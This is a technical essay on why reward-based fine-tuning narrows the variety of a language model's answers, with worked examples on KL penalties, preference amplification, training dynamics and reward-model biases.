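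The poems are a good argument against weighted sums but not against scalars in general, because a developer can score each poem by the lower of its two numbers, which gives 0, 0 and 4. A developer can also number a finite list of answers in lexicographic order. The objection to scalars does hold when the goal concerns averages over many answers, as with the two groups of readers, because the linearity proof applies there.

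Vamplew and colleagues also argue, more practically, that an agent learning from separate rewards can adapt quickly when priorities change, whereas a single total does not show how much each quality contributed. For example, separate scores for clarity and originality can serve both an editor who wants clarity and one who wants originality.

The two sides are also partly discussing different questions. The main claim of *Reward is enough* is about which abilities arise from pursuing a reward, and Silver and colleagues distinguish it from Sutton's conjecture that rewards can represent every goal. The theorems about what rewards can express do not refute that claim, because a reward that cannot express a demand for variety might still produce a very skilled writer.

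Using several rewards lets a developer specify more. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that a reward with several dimensions can characterise every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies (policies that do not randomise). For the two metaphors, one reward could count A's and another B's, with at least one of each required, so that only AB and BA pass. But if the requirement applies to averages, a random policy can satisfy it without providing variety. A model that gives AA half the time and BB half the time averages one of each, but no user ever receives both.

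### Scoring the set, or changing the reward

The best defence of scalar rewards is to accept the linearity proof but score pairs of answers instead of single answers. For example, the pairs AB and BA could score 2, and AA and BB could score 1. This is still an ordinary scalar reward, but its outcomes are pairs, so preferring AB to AA no longer violates independence. The expected reward is linear in the probabilities of the pairs but nonlinear in the probabilities of single answers, because two independent draws produce A and then B with probability p(A)p(B).

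The framework of Bowling and colleagues allows for this, since a designer's goals may depend on things that the designer observes and the agent does not. A set-level reward applies this idea in training by scoring a group of answers together. A user can do something similar by asking for five metaphors in one answer, so that the reward model scores all five together. But when separate answers are scored as a group, each answer's value depends on the others, so the developer needs a rule for dividing the group's score among them.

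Alternatively, each answer can keep its own score if the scores change during training. In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) study goals that are curved functions of how often an agent takes each action in each state. One such goal is to maximise entropy, or spread behaviour as evenly as possible. They prove that a fixed reward is not sufficient in general, because every fixed reward has at least one optimal policy that does not randomise, while some goals, including entropy, require a policy that does.

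Their solution is a game between two algorithms. One sets the reward for each action from the average behaviour so far, and the other trains a policy to maximise that reward. For two draws from A and B, the goal is to minimise Σp², and the method sets each answer's reward to −2 times its average share in earlier rounds. If the model starts by always giving A, the game proceeds as follows.

| Round | Reward for A | Reward for B | Best model this round | Average share of A so far |
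|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None yet | None yet | Always A | 100% |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | Always B | 50% |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | Tie; say always A | 67% |
| 4 | −1.33 | −0.67 | Always B | 50% |

The average approaches an even mix. Zahavy and colleagues show that, with suitable algorithms, the shortfall after K rounds is at most of order 1/√K. But the guarantee applies to the average of the policies, and every model in the table still gives only one answer, so a developer who released only the latest model would lose the variety. To keep it, the developer would have to save the earlier models and choose one at random for each request. Zahavy and colleagues also suggest giving the changing rewards to neural-network agents, but only as a heuristic.

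### When pooled preferences fit no scores

So far, the scores have come from someone who knows what each answer is worth. In preference tuning, a reward model infers them from comparisons, and comparisons made by several people may not fit any set of scores. Suppose three equal-sized groups of raters rank three answers as follows.

| Group | Favourite | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
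| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two thirds of the raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Social choice theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. No single score per answer can agree with all three majorities, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer with a two-thirds chance of winning must score ln 2, or about 0.69, higher than its rival. The three leads around the cycle would have to add up to 2.08, but the differences between any three scores around a cycle add up to zero, so no set of scores can match all three probabilities. The best-fitting scores are equal and predict a 50% chance for every pair. Every rater here has a clear favourite, but raters with no preference would produce the same scores.

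A natural solution is to give each of the three answers equally often. Any single answer loses to one of the others among two thirds of the raters, but an even mix wins half its comparisons against each answer. Skalse and Abate give the similar example of rock, paper, scissors, where no Markov reward makes playing the three moves equally often the only optimal policy.

Raters can disagree without producing a cycle. If two thirds of them rank the answers A, B, C and the rest rank them C, B, A, the majorities are consistent, and scores can reproduce their order but not the percentages. To match the two-thirds majorities for A over B and for B over C, each score difference must be 0.69. Together, these differences imply that 80% of raters prefer A to C, but only 67% do. Finding out how often real raters disagree in either way requires studies of human preferences.

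Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, ask how this problem depends on how much detail a reward model can register. A reward model converts an answer into a list of numbers, its representation, and computes the score from that list, so two answers with the same representation must have the same score. Dong and colleagues divide the model's excess loss, meaning how much worse its predictions are than the best possible ones, into two parts. The embedding loss comes from merging answers that raters distinguish. The agreement cost comes from preferences that no scores can fit, even after the merging.

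If a representation cannot distinguish A from C in the cycle above, each remaining comparison averages out to 50%, so the agreement cost is zero and all of the loss is embedding loss. A representation that separates all three answers has no embedding loss, but single scores cannot reproduce the cycle, so all of the loss is agreement cost. The loss is the same in both cases, about 0.057 per comparison between different answers in natural-log units.

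Dong and colleagues prove that as a representation becomes finer, their measure of embedding error cannot rise and a lower bound on the frequency of visible cycles cannot fall. The result extends to DPO. They tested the result on synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and human judgements of chatbot conversations. As the representations became finer, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose, and total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level.

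That last finding is not a good reason to prefer coarse reward models. When one representation contains all the information in another, a model using it can ignore the extra detail and reproduce the coarser model's scores, so the lowest achievable loss can't rise. If total loss did rise, it must be because of how the scores were fitted or restricted, not because of the cycles alone. Cycles do set a minimum loss for every scalar reward model, however detailed its representation.

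### From possible rewards to trained models

None of these theorems predicts how varied a trained model will be. They compare policies by expected reward, and Abel and colleagues explicitly set aside how reward affects learning. When several policies are optimal, the theorems give no reason to expect one over another. A reward that cannot favour variety does not necessarily destroy it either. Under GRPO, for instance, once every answer in each group is good, the remaining variety can survive.

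An experiment by Abel and colleagues shows how a reward can express a set of good behaviours while the learner ends up with only one. An agent crossed a small grid with a goal square and a fire, slipping sideways 35% of the time. Two cautious policies were acceptable, and an algorithm constructed a reward that made both optimal. The researchers then trained agents with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and picks the one with the highest estimate. The agents soon matched one of the two policies. The researchers counted this as complete success because they measured only the distance to the nearest acceptable policy.

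## Theory: how reward maximisation concentrates a model's answers

In the grid experiment by Abel and colleagues, each trained agent kept only one of two equally good policies. A model can lose good answers either because the objective favours only a few of them even when optimised perfectly, or because training moves towards a few answers although the optimum contains more. These causes need different remedies, so it helps to work out the optimum before asking how training approaches it.

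### Maximising reward alone

When a model is trained only to maximise expected reward and one answer has the highest score, the optimal model gives that answer every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Neither better exploration nor a more accurate reward prevents it, because the optimal model still gives only the highest-scoring answer. If several answers tie for the highest score, the optimal model can divide the probability among them in any way, as in the opening example.

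Ties are common with verifiable rewards but rare with reward models, whose scores can differ in any decimal place. If a reward model gives twenty good metaphors different scores between 0.90 and 0.92, a perfectly optimised model will produce only the one that scored 0.92.

Korbak and colleagues argue that a spread of answers is useful even to someone who wants only the best summary or translation. The spread shows how uncertain the model is, and methods that compare many answers, such as majority voting, can do much better than taking the single most likely answer.

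### The optimum with a KL penalty

With a KL penalty of strength β, the objective for a model π and a reference model π_ref is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)].

The reward r(y) equals β ln e^(r(y)/β), so it can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / (π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β))].

The terms π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) don't generally add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, Z, turns them into probabilities:

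π\*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

The objective then equals β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and π\*. That divergence is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, so π\* is the only optimum. KL-penalised training and DPO both have π\* as their target distribution. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the evidence and π\* as the posterior.

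Z cancels when we compare two answers:

π\*(A) / π\*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × e^((r_A − r_B)/β).

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) derives most of its conclusions from this ratio. Suppose the reference model gives answer A with probability 30% and answer B with probability 2%. If their rewards are equal, the exponential factor is 1 at every β, so A stays 15 times as likely as B. Weakening the penalty moves probability from bad answers to both good ones without changing the ratio between them.

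Now suppose B scores 0.1 more than A. The two are equally likely when e^(0.1/β) = 15, which gives a β of about 0.037. The target distribution favours A above that value and B below it. At β = 0.01, the exponential factor is about 22,000, so B has more than 99.9% of their combined probability. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this kind of prediction in a simulation with two good regions. The formula predicted a switch at β = 0.132, and the trained model's preference switched between 0.15 and 0.10. They describe a β of 0.001 as common, and at that value a lead of 0.1 multiplies the odds by more than 10^43.

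The usual penalty averages over the tuned model's own answers, and machine-learning researchers call it reverse KL. Forward KL averages over the reference model's answers instead, so it becomes very large if the tuned model abandons something that the reference model often produces. For that reason, many researchers expect it to preserve variety. GX-Chen and colleagues show that its optimum is

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

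where Λ is a constant, higher than any reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Answers with equal rewards have equal denominators, so A again stays 15 times as likely as B. The table gives B's share when A and B are the only possible answers.

| β | Equal rewards, either penalty | B scores 0.1 more, reverse KL | B scores 0.1 more, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 7% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 6% | 15% | 25% |
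| 0.037 | 6% | 50% | 66% |
| 0.01 | 6% | 99.9% | 91% |
| 0.001 | 6% | Practically 100% | 99% |

Forward KL leaves the lower-scoring answer, A, with more probability than reverse KL does only when the penalty is very weak. At β = 0.01, A keeps 9% of the probability, compared with 0.07% under reverse KL, but at β = 0.1 it keeps 75%, compared with 85%. Forward KL also can't correct an imbalance that comes from the reference model, and if the penalty is weak enough, B still gets almost all the probability.

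Korbak and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preventing collapse, while GX-Chen and colleagues say in their title that penalised training is designed to collapse. Both rely on the same formula. The title is too strong for tied rewards, because the target distribution is then exactly as varied among good answers as the reference model was. GX-Chen and colleagues call a target diverse only if every high-reward answer has a high probability, a standard that an uneven reference model fails before tuning begins. Their method, MARA, adjusts the rewards to meet this standard. Their warning is more convincing for graded rewards, where small differences in score can remove good answers that the reference model produced often.

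### Why developers use weak penalties

A strong penalty would keep those differences small, but it would also leave more probability on bad answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) works out the trade-off for rewards of 1 and 0. The odds of a good answer under the target distribution are the reference model's odds times e^(1/β). In the opening example, good metaphors have a total probability of 40% before tuning. Raising that to 90% requires a β of about 0.38, and 99% requires about 0.2. For a problem that the reference model solves only 1% of the time, reaching 99% requires a β of about 0.11.

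As β approaches zero, the target distribution approaches the reference model with its bad answers removed and the rest scaled up in proportion. Dymetman calls this the filtered model. In the metaphor example, it gives each of the twenty good answers a probability of 5%. Dymetman proves that the filtered model is closer to the reference model than any other model that is always correct.

A weak penalty therefore does no harm to the target distribution when good answers have equal rewards. When rewards are graded, β controls both how strongly the target favours good answers over bad ones and how strongly it favours some good answers over others. Suppose the reference model gives two good metaphors equally often, but one has a reward 0.5 higher. At β = 0.1, the target makes that metaphor about 148 times as likely as the other. The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, since multiplying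 every reward by ten changes the target in the same way as dividing β by ten.

### How small majorities become near-certainties

Preference tuning produces graded rewards even when answers differ only in how many people like them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if a share p of raters prefers A to B, A's score is higher by ln[p/(1 − p)]. Substituting this into the ratio formula gives

π\*(A) / π\*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β).

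*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves an equivalent result for RLHF and DPO. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the reference model gives the two equally often. The raters' odds in favour of A are 1.5 to 1. At β = 0.1, the odds in the target distribution are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so A gets 98% of the probability. Slocum and colleagues put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1.

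| Raters who prefer A | A's share at β = 1 | A's share at β = 0.1 | A's share at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | Practically 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | Practically 100% |

Slocum and colleagues apply the result to word choice. They say that even if a reader has no strong preference between two synonyms, the optimal model would choose one nearly every time. This happens only if the reader has at least a slight preference and the penalty is very weak. With a 50/50 split, the model keeps the reference model's ratio of the two synonyms, and with a 51/49 split at β = 0.1, it still uses the less popular one 40% of the time.

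Another of their examples is a geometry problem that only coordinate methods can solve, although 60% of the preferred attempts use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates. They suggest that a tuned model might keep trying the wrong approach. If the reference model used both approaches equally often, the tuned model would use coordinates in 1.7% of attempts at β = 0.1, and there would be an 82% chance that at least one in a hundred attempts used them. At β = 0.01, the tuned model would practically never use coordinates.

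Whether this amplification is a fault depends on why the raters disagree. If A is better and 40% of the raters made a mistake, a model that nearly always gives A corrects their errors, much as a majority vote would. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge this benefit. But if the 40% want something different, the model rarely gives it to them.

### Preference collapse and the reference model

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which a model virtually disregards minority preferences. Without a penalty, a 51% majority is enough to cause this, because the majority's answer scores higher and the optimal model gives only that answer. Xiao and colleagues want the model to match the raters' split, so that an answer preferred by 60% of raters appears 60% of the time.

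Xiao and colleagues trace the failure mainly to a reference model that already favours one answer. Even at β = 1, the target distribution matches the raters only if the reference model gives both answers equally often. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A but the reference model gives B 15 times as often. The target distribution then gives A only 9% of the two answers' combined probability, so preference collapse can also suppress the majority's choice. Lowering β to 0.1 would raise A's share to 79%. The weaker penalty reduces the reference model's influence but exaggerates the raters' majority. The paper also shows that replacing the KL divergence with others from the broad family of f-divergences does not remove the reference model's influence.

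Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from two reference models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. In many pairs, one answer had nearly all of the combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suggest that differences in length may be responsible. If each token has a probability of 50%, ten extra tokens make an answer 1,024 times less likely.

This makes the measurement weak evidence about modes. A mode's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all its wordings, and a long answer usually has far more possible wordings than a short one. Two metaphors could be equally common even if a typical sentence expressing one were thousands of times more likely than a typical sentence expressing the other. To measure the imbalance between modes, researchers would first have to group the answers by mode.

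Both papers attribute the majority's advantage to the KL penalty, but removing the penalty would give the majority's preferred answers all the probability. The problem is that one coefficient controls both how closely the model follows the reference model and how sharply it favours high scores. Slocum and colleagues' method, Soft Preference Learning, gives each its own coefficient.

### The feedback loop during learning

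Training may never reach the target distribution. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the learning process itself makes collapse inevitable. They study a simplified model in which each answer i has its own adjustable logit, a probability p_i and an advantage a_i, which is its reward minus the model's current average reward. Under exact gradient ascent in very small steps, the answer's logit rises at the rate p_i a_i. The factor p_i appears because the model samples likely answers more often and so reinforces them more often.

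For any two answers, it follows that

rate of change of ln(p_A / p_B) = p_A a_A − p_B a_B.

If A and B are equally good, both have the same advantage a, and the rate is (p_A − p_B)a. Whenever a is positive, the more likely answer's lead grows, which makes its future updates larger. Sinha and colleagues conclude from this that a model collapses onto one answer even when rewards are equal, whatever the exploration strategy, entropy bonus or optimisation algorithm.

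The feedback is real, but it needs bad answers to keep it going, since all the advantages are zero once every answer is good.

When bad answers remain, we can find out exactly where the process leads. Let z_A and z_B be the two logits. Each probability is e^z divided by the same sum S, so multiplying the rate at which z_A rises by e^(−z_A) gives a/S, and the same calculation for B also gives a/S. The quantity

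e^(−z_A) − e^(−z_B)

therefore never changes. If A starts ahead, training keeps raising z_A without limit, so e^(−z_A) shrinks to zero. The constant difference then forces e^(−z_B) to settle at a positive value, which means B's logit stops rising while A's continues. A wins in the limit.

However, it wins slowly. Suppose A starts at 30%, B at 20% and a single bad answer at 50%, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The model then goes through these stages.

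| Total for good answers | A's probability | B's probability | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 62% | 28% | 2.25 |
| 99% | 82% | 17% | 4.8 |
| 99.9% | 93% | 7% | 13 |
| 99.99% | 97% | 3% | 38 |

B becomes more common at first, because both good answers take probability from the bad one. Its later decline is driven by the model's remaining errors, which become increasingly rare. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that exact gradient ascent brings the expected reward to within order 1/t of its maximum after t steps. In this example the shortfall shrinks at about that rate, so going from 99% to 99.99% takes roughly a hundred times as many steps as reaching 99%. When several actions tie for best, the proof tracks only their total probability, so it doesn't guarantee anything about how the model divides that total.

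GRPO divides advantages by their standard deviation, which multiplies the updates for good and bad answers by the same factor. With large groups and no limit on step size, the model would pass through the same stages, only faster.

The factor p_i can also temporarily favour a worse answer. In an example from *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, the best action starts with a probability of 1%, a worse one with 5% and a third with 94%. Gradient ascent first moves towards the 5% action and needs more than 7,000 iterations to move away from it. If the two small starting probabilities are swapped, the model is close to the optimum after 100 iterations.

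### Why collapse is not inevitable

Natural gradient ascent removes the feedback between tied answers. It measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change, rather than by how much the logits change, as ordinary gradient ascent does. This cancels the factor p_i, so ln(p_A / p_B) changes at the rate r_A − r_B, and the ratio stays constant if the rewards are equal. In the example above, A and B would finish at 60% and 40%.

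In their abstract, Sinha and colleagues describe the log ratio as changing in proportion to the difference in rewards, which matches the natural gradient and not the equation they prove. The natural gradient leads to collapse when one answer has even a slightly higher reward, but it never changes the log ratio between tied answers. The claim that collapse is independent of the algorithm therefore fails for ties, the case that matters most with verifiable rewards.

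A KL penalty also changes the result. It replaces each reward r with r − β ln(p/p_ref), which falls as the answer's probability p rises relative to its probability p_ref in the reference model. At the target distribution, this adjusted reward is the same for every answer, so all the updates are zero. Two equally good answers therefore both survive, in the same ratio as in the reference model. Sinha and colleagues state that their equation holds as long as the objective remains expected return, and a penalised objective does not meet that condition. In summarising their claims, they say more cautiously that probability-weighted updates "contribute to collapse".

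A weak penalty may still do little within a normal training run. At the 99% stage in the table, the reward widens the ratio of A to B faster than the penalty narrows it unless β is above about 0.018. With a smaller β, the model keeps drifting from the reference ratio until fewer errors remain, and then returns slowly. If a developer stops training during the drift, the released model can be less varied than its target distribution.

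All these results treat every answer's logit as a separate parameter. In a language model, answers share weights, so reinforcing one answer also changes the probabilities of similar ones. This could speed up the feedback or slow it down. Sinha and colleagues aim to remove the feedback with IPS-GRPO, which divides each answer's reward by its frequency.

### Sampling noise

Exact gradient ascent leaves two answers tied if they start with equal rewards and equal probabilities. Real training estimates the gradient from a small sample. If a group contains eight good answers, each equally likely to be A or B, there is a 73% chance that one appears more often and gets the larger update. Lochab and colleagues prove that such imbalances are practically certain to arise over repeated groups, after which the average update favours whichever answer is ahead. In a small simulation with three equally likely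 correct answers and no KL penalty, GRPO collapsed onto an arbitrary one.

Lochab and colleagues compare the process to a Pólya urn, in which a person repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour. The urn generally settles at a random mixture of colours, so reinforcing what is drawn doesn't by itself lead to total collapse. The softmax update is more severe, because the leading answer is sampled more often and its logit also rises faster. But updates become rarer as the model makes fewer errors. When 99% of answers are good, 85% of groups of sixteen answers contain no errors and have no effect on the model.

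This account explains an experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues better than the target distribution does. They asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random number, 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally. With ordinary KL-penalised training at a range of penalty strengths, all but one of the runs ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which the model had favoured from the start. In the target distribution, the two numbers would have kept their original ratio. The number 2 can't have been too rare to sample, because many runs with adjusted rewards learned to give both numbers about equally often. So the ordinary runs probably learned to stop giving the other number.

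### The update-equation argument

In the forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, Turner and Einhorn (2023) attribute the problem to how PPO calculates advantages. In their example, a model completes "We had a" with "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5. After each attempt, the estimate of the expected reward is set to the reward just received. After "party", the estimate is 0.5, so "wedding" looks better than expected and its logit rises. After "wedding", the estimate is 1, so "party" looks worse than expected and its logit falls. Each alternation widens the gap between the two logits, and four attempts raise the probability of "wedding" from 50% to 88%. The gap can grow without limit, even though the model learns nothing new about either word.

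Commenters objected that the oscillating estimate results from the learning rate and doesn't cause the collapse. They are right that collapse doesn't require the oscillation. Even with a perfectly accurate average, "wedding" has a positive advantage as long as the model sometimes says "party", because expected reward is highest when the model says "wedding" every time. The example also depends on unequal rewards. If both words earned 1, the estimate would reach 1 after the first attempt and stay there, and the updates would stop.

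Turner and Einhorn's alternative subtracts a prediction for the word chosen, so updates stop once the model can predict each word's reward. In the simple example, the final logits are the starting logits plus the rewards, which puts "wedding" at about 62%. The resulting distribution is exactly the KL-penalised optimum at β = 1. One commenter objected that a model should not keep choosing a terrible option for the sake of variety, giving the example of a choice between saving a life and committing murder. Larger reward differences would make the terrible option rare, but the method would never eliminate it.

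Einhorn tried the method on a small transformer playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. With PPO, the model quickly settled on one strategy. With the alternative method, it kept a mixture, but the results varied between trials and the model may have been drifting towards random play. Turner also reports that later evidence made RLHF seem less responsible for mode collapse in language models than it had when Turner wrote the argument.

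### When the model cannot reach the optimum

The proofs about the target distribution assume that a model can represent any set of probabilities, but Dymetman considers a model that cannot. Such a model can give the same answer every time just by making each token of that answer likely. Reproducing the filtered model is harder because it requires the right probabilities at every point where some continuations lead to correct answers and others don't. For some simple checks, no model of the usual kind can do this exactly.

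Suppose a model can give all twenty good metaphors evenly only if it also gives the bad one 5% of the time. Its average reward is 0.95 and its KL penalty, before multiplying by β, is 0.70. The single-answer model has an average reward of 1 and a penalty of 3.91. The varied model scores higher than the single-answer model when β is above about 0.016, and lower below that. A weak enough penalty therefore favours collapse, although the ideal optimum at the same β would keep all twenty answers. Dymetman presents this as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee, because it depends on how much accuracy a real model must give up for variety.

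Dymetman illustrates the mechanism with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, so 9 of the 27 sequences are correct. The trained model generates the last token from the middle one alone, without access to the first.

| β | Most likely sequences after training |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 at 37%, with the rest spread over many sequences |
| 0.2 | 000 at 63%, 111 at 20%, 222 at 14% |
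| 0.1 | 000 at 97% |
| 0.01 | 000 at 99.6% |

Dymetman shows that the same kind of model can stay much closer to the filtered model when trained on a different objective. But that version is correct only about 39% of the time, so most of its variety comes from wrong answers.

The model's limits explain only part of the collapse in this example. To always be correct, the model must follow each middle token with a fixed last token, so each middle token can have only one first token. The model can therefore produce at most three of the nine correct sequences, such as 000, 111 and 222. Mixing these three in the reference model's proportions is fully correct and closer to the reference model than producing 000 alone, so the mixture has a higher penalised score at every positive β. Gradient ascent from the reference model still ended at a single sequence, even though the objective does not favour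 going from three sequences to one.

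## Studies of human preferences and reward models

A model trained with a KL penalty keeps twenty equally good metaphors in their original proportions only if they get equal scores. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four popular reward models score equally good answers equally. One prompt was "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several correct answers because the tournament includes singles and doubles. Skywork V1, one of the reward models, gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, scored slightly higher than Farah, at −18.8. If a developer trained on these scores without rescaling them, the 18-point gap would multiply Djokovic's odds over Farah by about 66 million, even at β = 1.

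For a larger test, Viswanathan and colleagues used prompts from the benchmark RewardBench 2 that have several acceptable answers. They treated all acceptable answers to a prompt as equally good and all unacceptable ones as equally bad. They counted two scores as equal if they differed by no more than 10% of the spread of scores for that prompt. The reward models scored the acceptable answer clearly higher in 93% to 99% of pairs with one acceptable and one unacceptable answer, but they gave equal scores to only 35% to 45% of the pairs treated as equal. The second figure somewhat understates the models' performance, because it includes pairs of unacceptable answers, and one of those can be worse than the other.

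### Ratings of open-ended answers

For requests without a checkable list of right answers, researchers have to ask people which answers are equally good. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 31,250 judgements on 50 prompts from their Infinity-Chat collection of real chatbot requests, with 25 people judging each item. Of these, 18,750 are ratings of single answers from 1 to 5, and 12,500 are comparisons of two answers. The raters often disagreed, and on some pairs their choices were spread almost evenly from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. (The paper is better known for its claims about how similar models' answers are, which Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute.)

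Jiang and colleagues compared the average human rating of each answer with its probability under 56 language models, its scores from six reward models, and its ratings by AI judges. The table gives average rank correlations, where 1 means the same order as the human ratings and 0 means no relationship.

| Answers included | Language-model probability | Reward models | AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
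| All 750 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| The 40% with the most similar ratings, across all prompts | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| The 40% with the most similar ratings, within each prompt | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| The 30 most disputed, by entropy of the ratings | −0.11 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| The 30 most disputed, by share of raters outside the majority | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that automatic scores match human ratings less well when answers are similar in quality or when raters disagree. The first finding is partly a statistical effect, because correlations fall when the range of values shrinks. Halving the spread of human ratings would by itself lower a correlation of 0.33 to about 0.17. The drop for reward models was small when the researchers chose answers of similar quality within each prompt, which is closer to how training compares them. Correlation also ignores the size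 of the gaps between scores, so it doesn't show whether equally good answers got equal scores.

The finding about disagreement depends on the measure used. The reward models' correlation disappeared by one measure and rose slightly by another. With only 30 answers, chance alone typically moves a correlation by about 0.2. The low correlations on the full set are more worrying, ranging from 0.08 for the worst of the six reward models to 0.46 for the best.

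### A preference for likely text

On the full set, an answer's probability under an ordinary language model matched human ratings at least as well as the reward models did. This fits the typicality bias that Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Verbalized Sampling*, in which raters favour familiar, predictable text. They cite psychological findings that people come to like what they see often and tend to judge easily processed text as more truthful. They propose the prompting method named in the title as a remedy.

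To test for the bias, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. They then measured how probable each answer was under an untuned model, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to predict which answer people had rated more helpful. The weight on log-probability, α, would be zero if raters had no preference for more probable answers. It was 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B as the untuned model and 0.65 using GLM 4.5. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other had about a 59% chance of being rated more helpful.

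The bias also appeared in four other preference datasets, though the answers in these pairs were not matched on correctness. The preferred answer was the more probable one in 52% to 62% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. GPT-4 rated the answers in one of these datasets, so using an AI rater doesn't avoid the problem.

Two answers matched on correctness can still differ in quality. One may be clearer, better organised or more complete, and clear writing may also be more predictable. Some of the measured α could therefore be a reasonable preference for better writing.

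Zhang, Yu and colleagues write the reward as the answer's true value plus a bonus for typicality:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y).

Substituting this into the formula for the target distribution gives

π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × e^(r_true(y)/β) × e^((α/β) ln π_ref(y)) = π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(r_true(y)/β).

For equally good answers, the last factor is the same, so the ratio of their probabilities is the reference model's ratio raised to the power 1 + α/β. Without the bias, the exponent is 1 and the ratio stays the same. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 2^6 = 64 times as likely. Weakening the penalty to β = 0.01 raises the exponent to 51.

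But the measured α does not support a ratio of 64:1 for ordinary answers. The formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, whereas the regression used the average log-probability per token. For two answers of n tokens each, the difference in averages is 1/n of the total difference, so the exponent becomes 1 + α/(nβ).

| Length of both answers | Exponent at α = 0.5, β = 0.1 | A 2:1 ratio becomes |
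|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 6 | 64:1 |
| 10 tokens | 1.5 | 2.8:1 |
| 100 tokens | 1.05 | 2.1:1 |

The bias can still have a large effect when one answer is more predictable throughout. A lead of one standard deviation per token multiplies the odds of winning a comparison by 1.42. At β = 0.1, the target distribution raises this to the tenth power, which multiplies the more typical answer's probability relative to the other by about 33, on top of any lead it already had. How much variety this removes depends on how much good answers to the same prompt differ in typicality.

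Collecting more comparisons would not help, because even a perfectly estimated reward can keep the bias, as Skobelev and colleagues point out. Zhang, Yu and colleagues call this bias a fundamental cause of mode collapse. Their ratings show that the preference exists, and the formula shows its effect under ideal optimisation, but neither measures how much it contributes to a real model's repetitiveness. To find out, researchers could train two copies of one model, subtract the typicality bonus from the reward for one of them, and count the modes in each copy's answers.

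### Hidden context

Raters may also score equally good answers differently because they want different things. A preference dataset usually records which answer someone chose, but not who they were or what they wanted. Researchers call this missing information "hidden context", and Viswanathan and colleagues list it as a possible cause of unequal scores.

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that a loved one has died. Answer A is a good secular reply, B is a good religious reply, and C is a clumsy religious reply. Suppose also that 60% of the raters are secular and rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst, while the other 40% are religious and rank them B, C, A. If the developers collect comparisons only between A and B, the Bradley–Terry formula gives A a score 0.41 higher than B's.

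Now suppose they compare all three pairs equally often. The fitted scores then rank the answers by average win rate, an ordering that social choice theorists call the Borda count. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. B's score is therefore about 0.30 higher than A's, and the reward model predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, although only 40% do.

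Adding a poor answer that nobody ranked first reversed the order of the two good ones, even though no rater changed their mind. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability and β is 0.1, the target distribution favors A by about 58 to 1 under the first set of scores, as in the earlier example of a 60% majority, and B by about 21 to 1 under the second. In both cases, one group of readers almost never gets the reply it wants.

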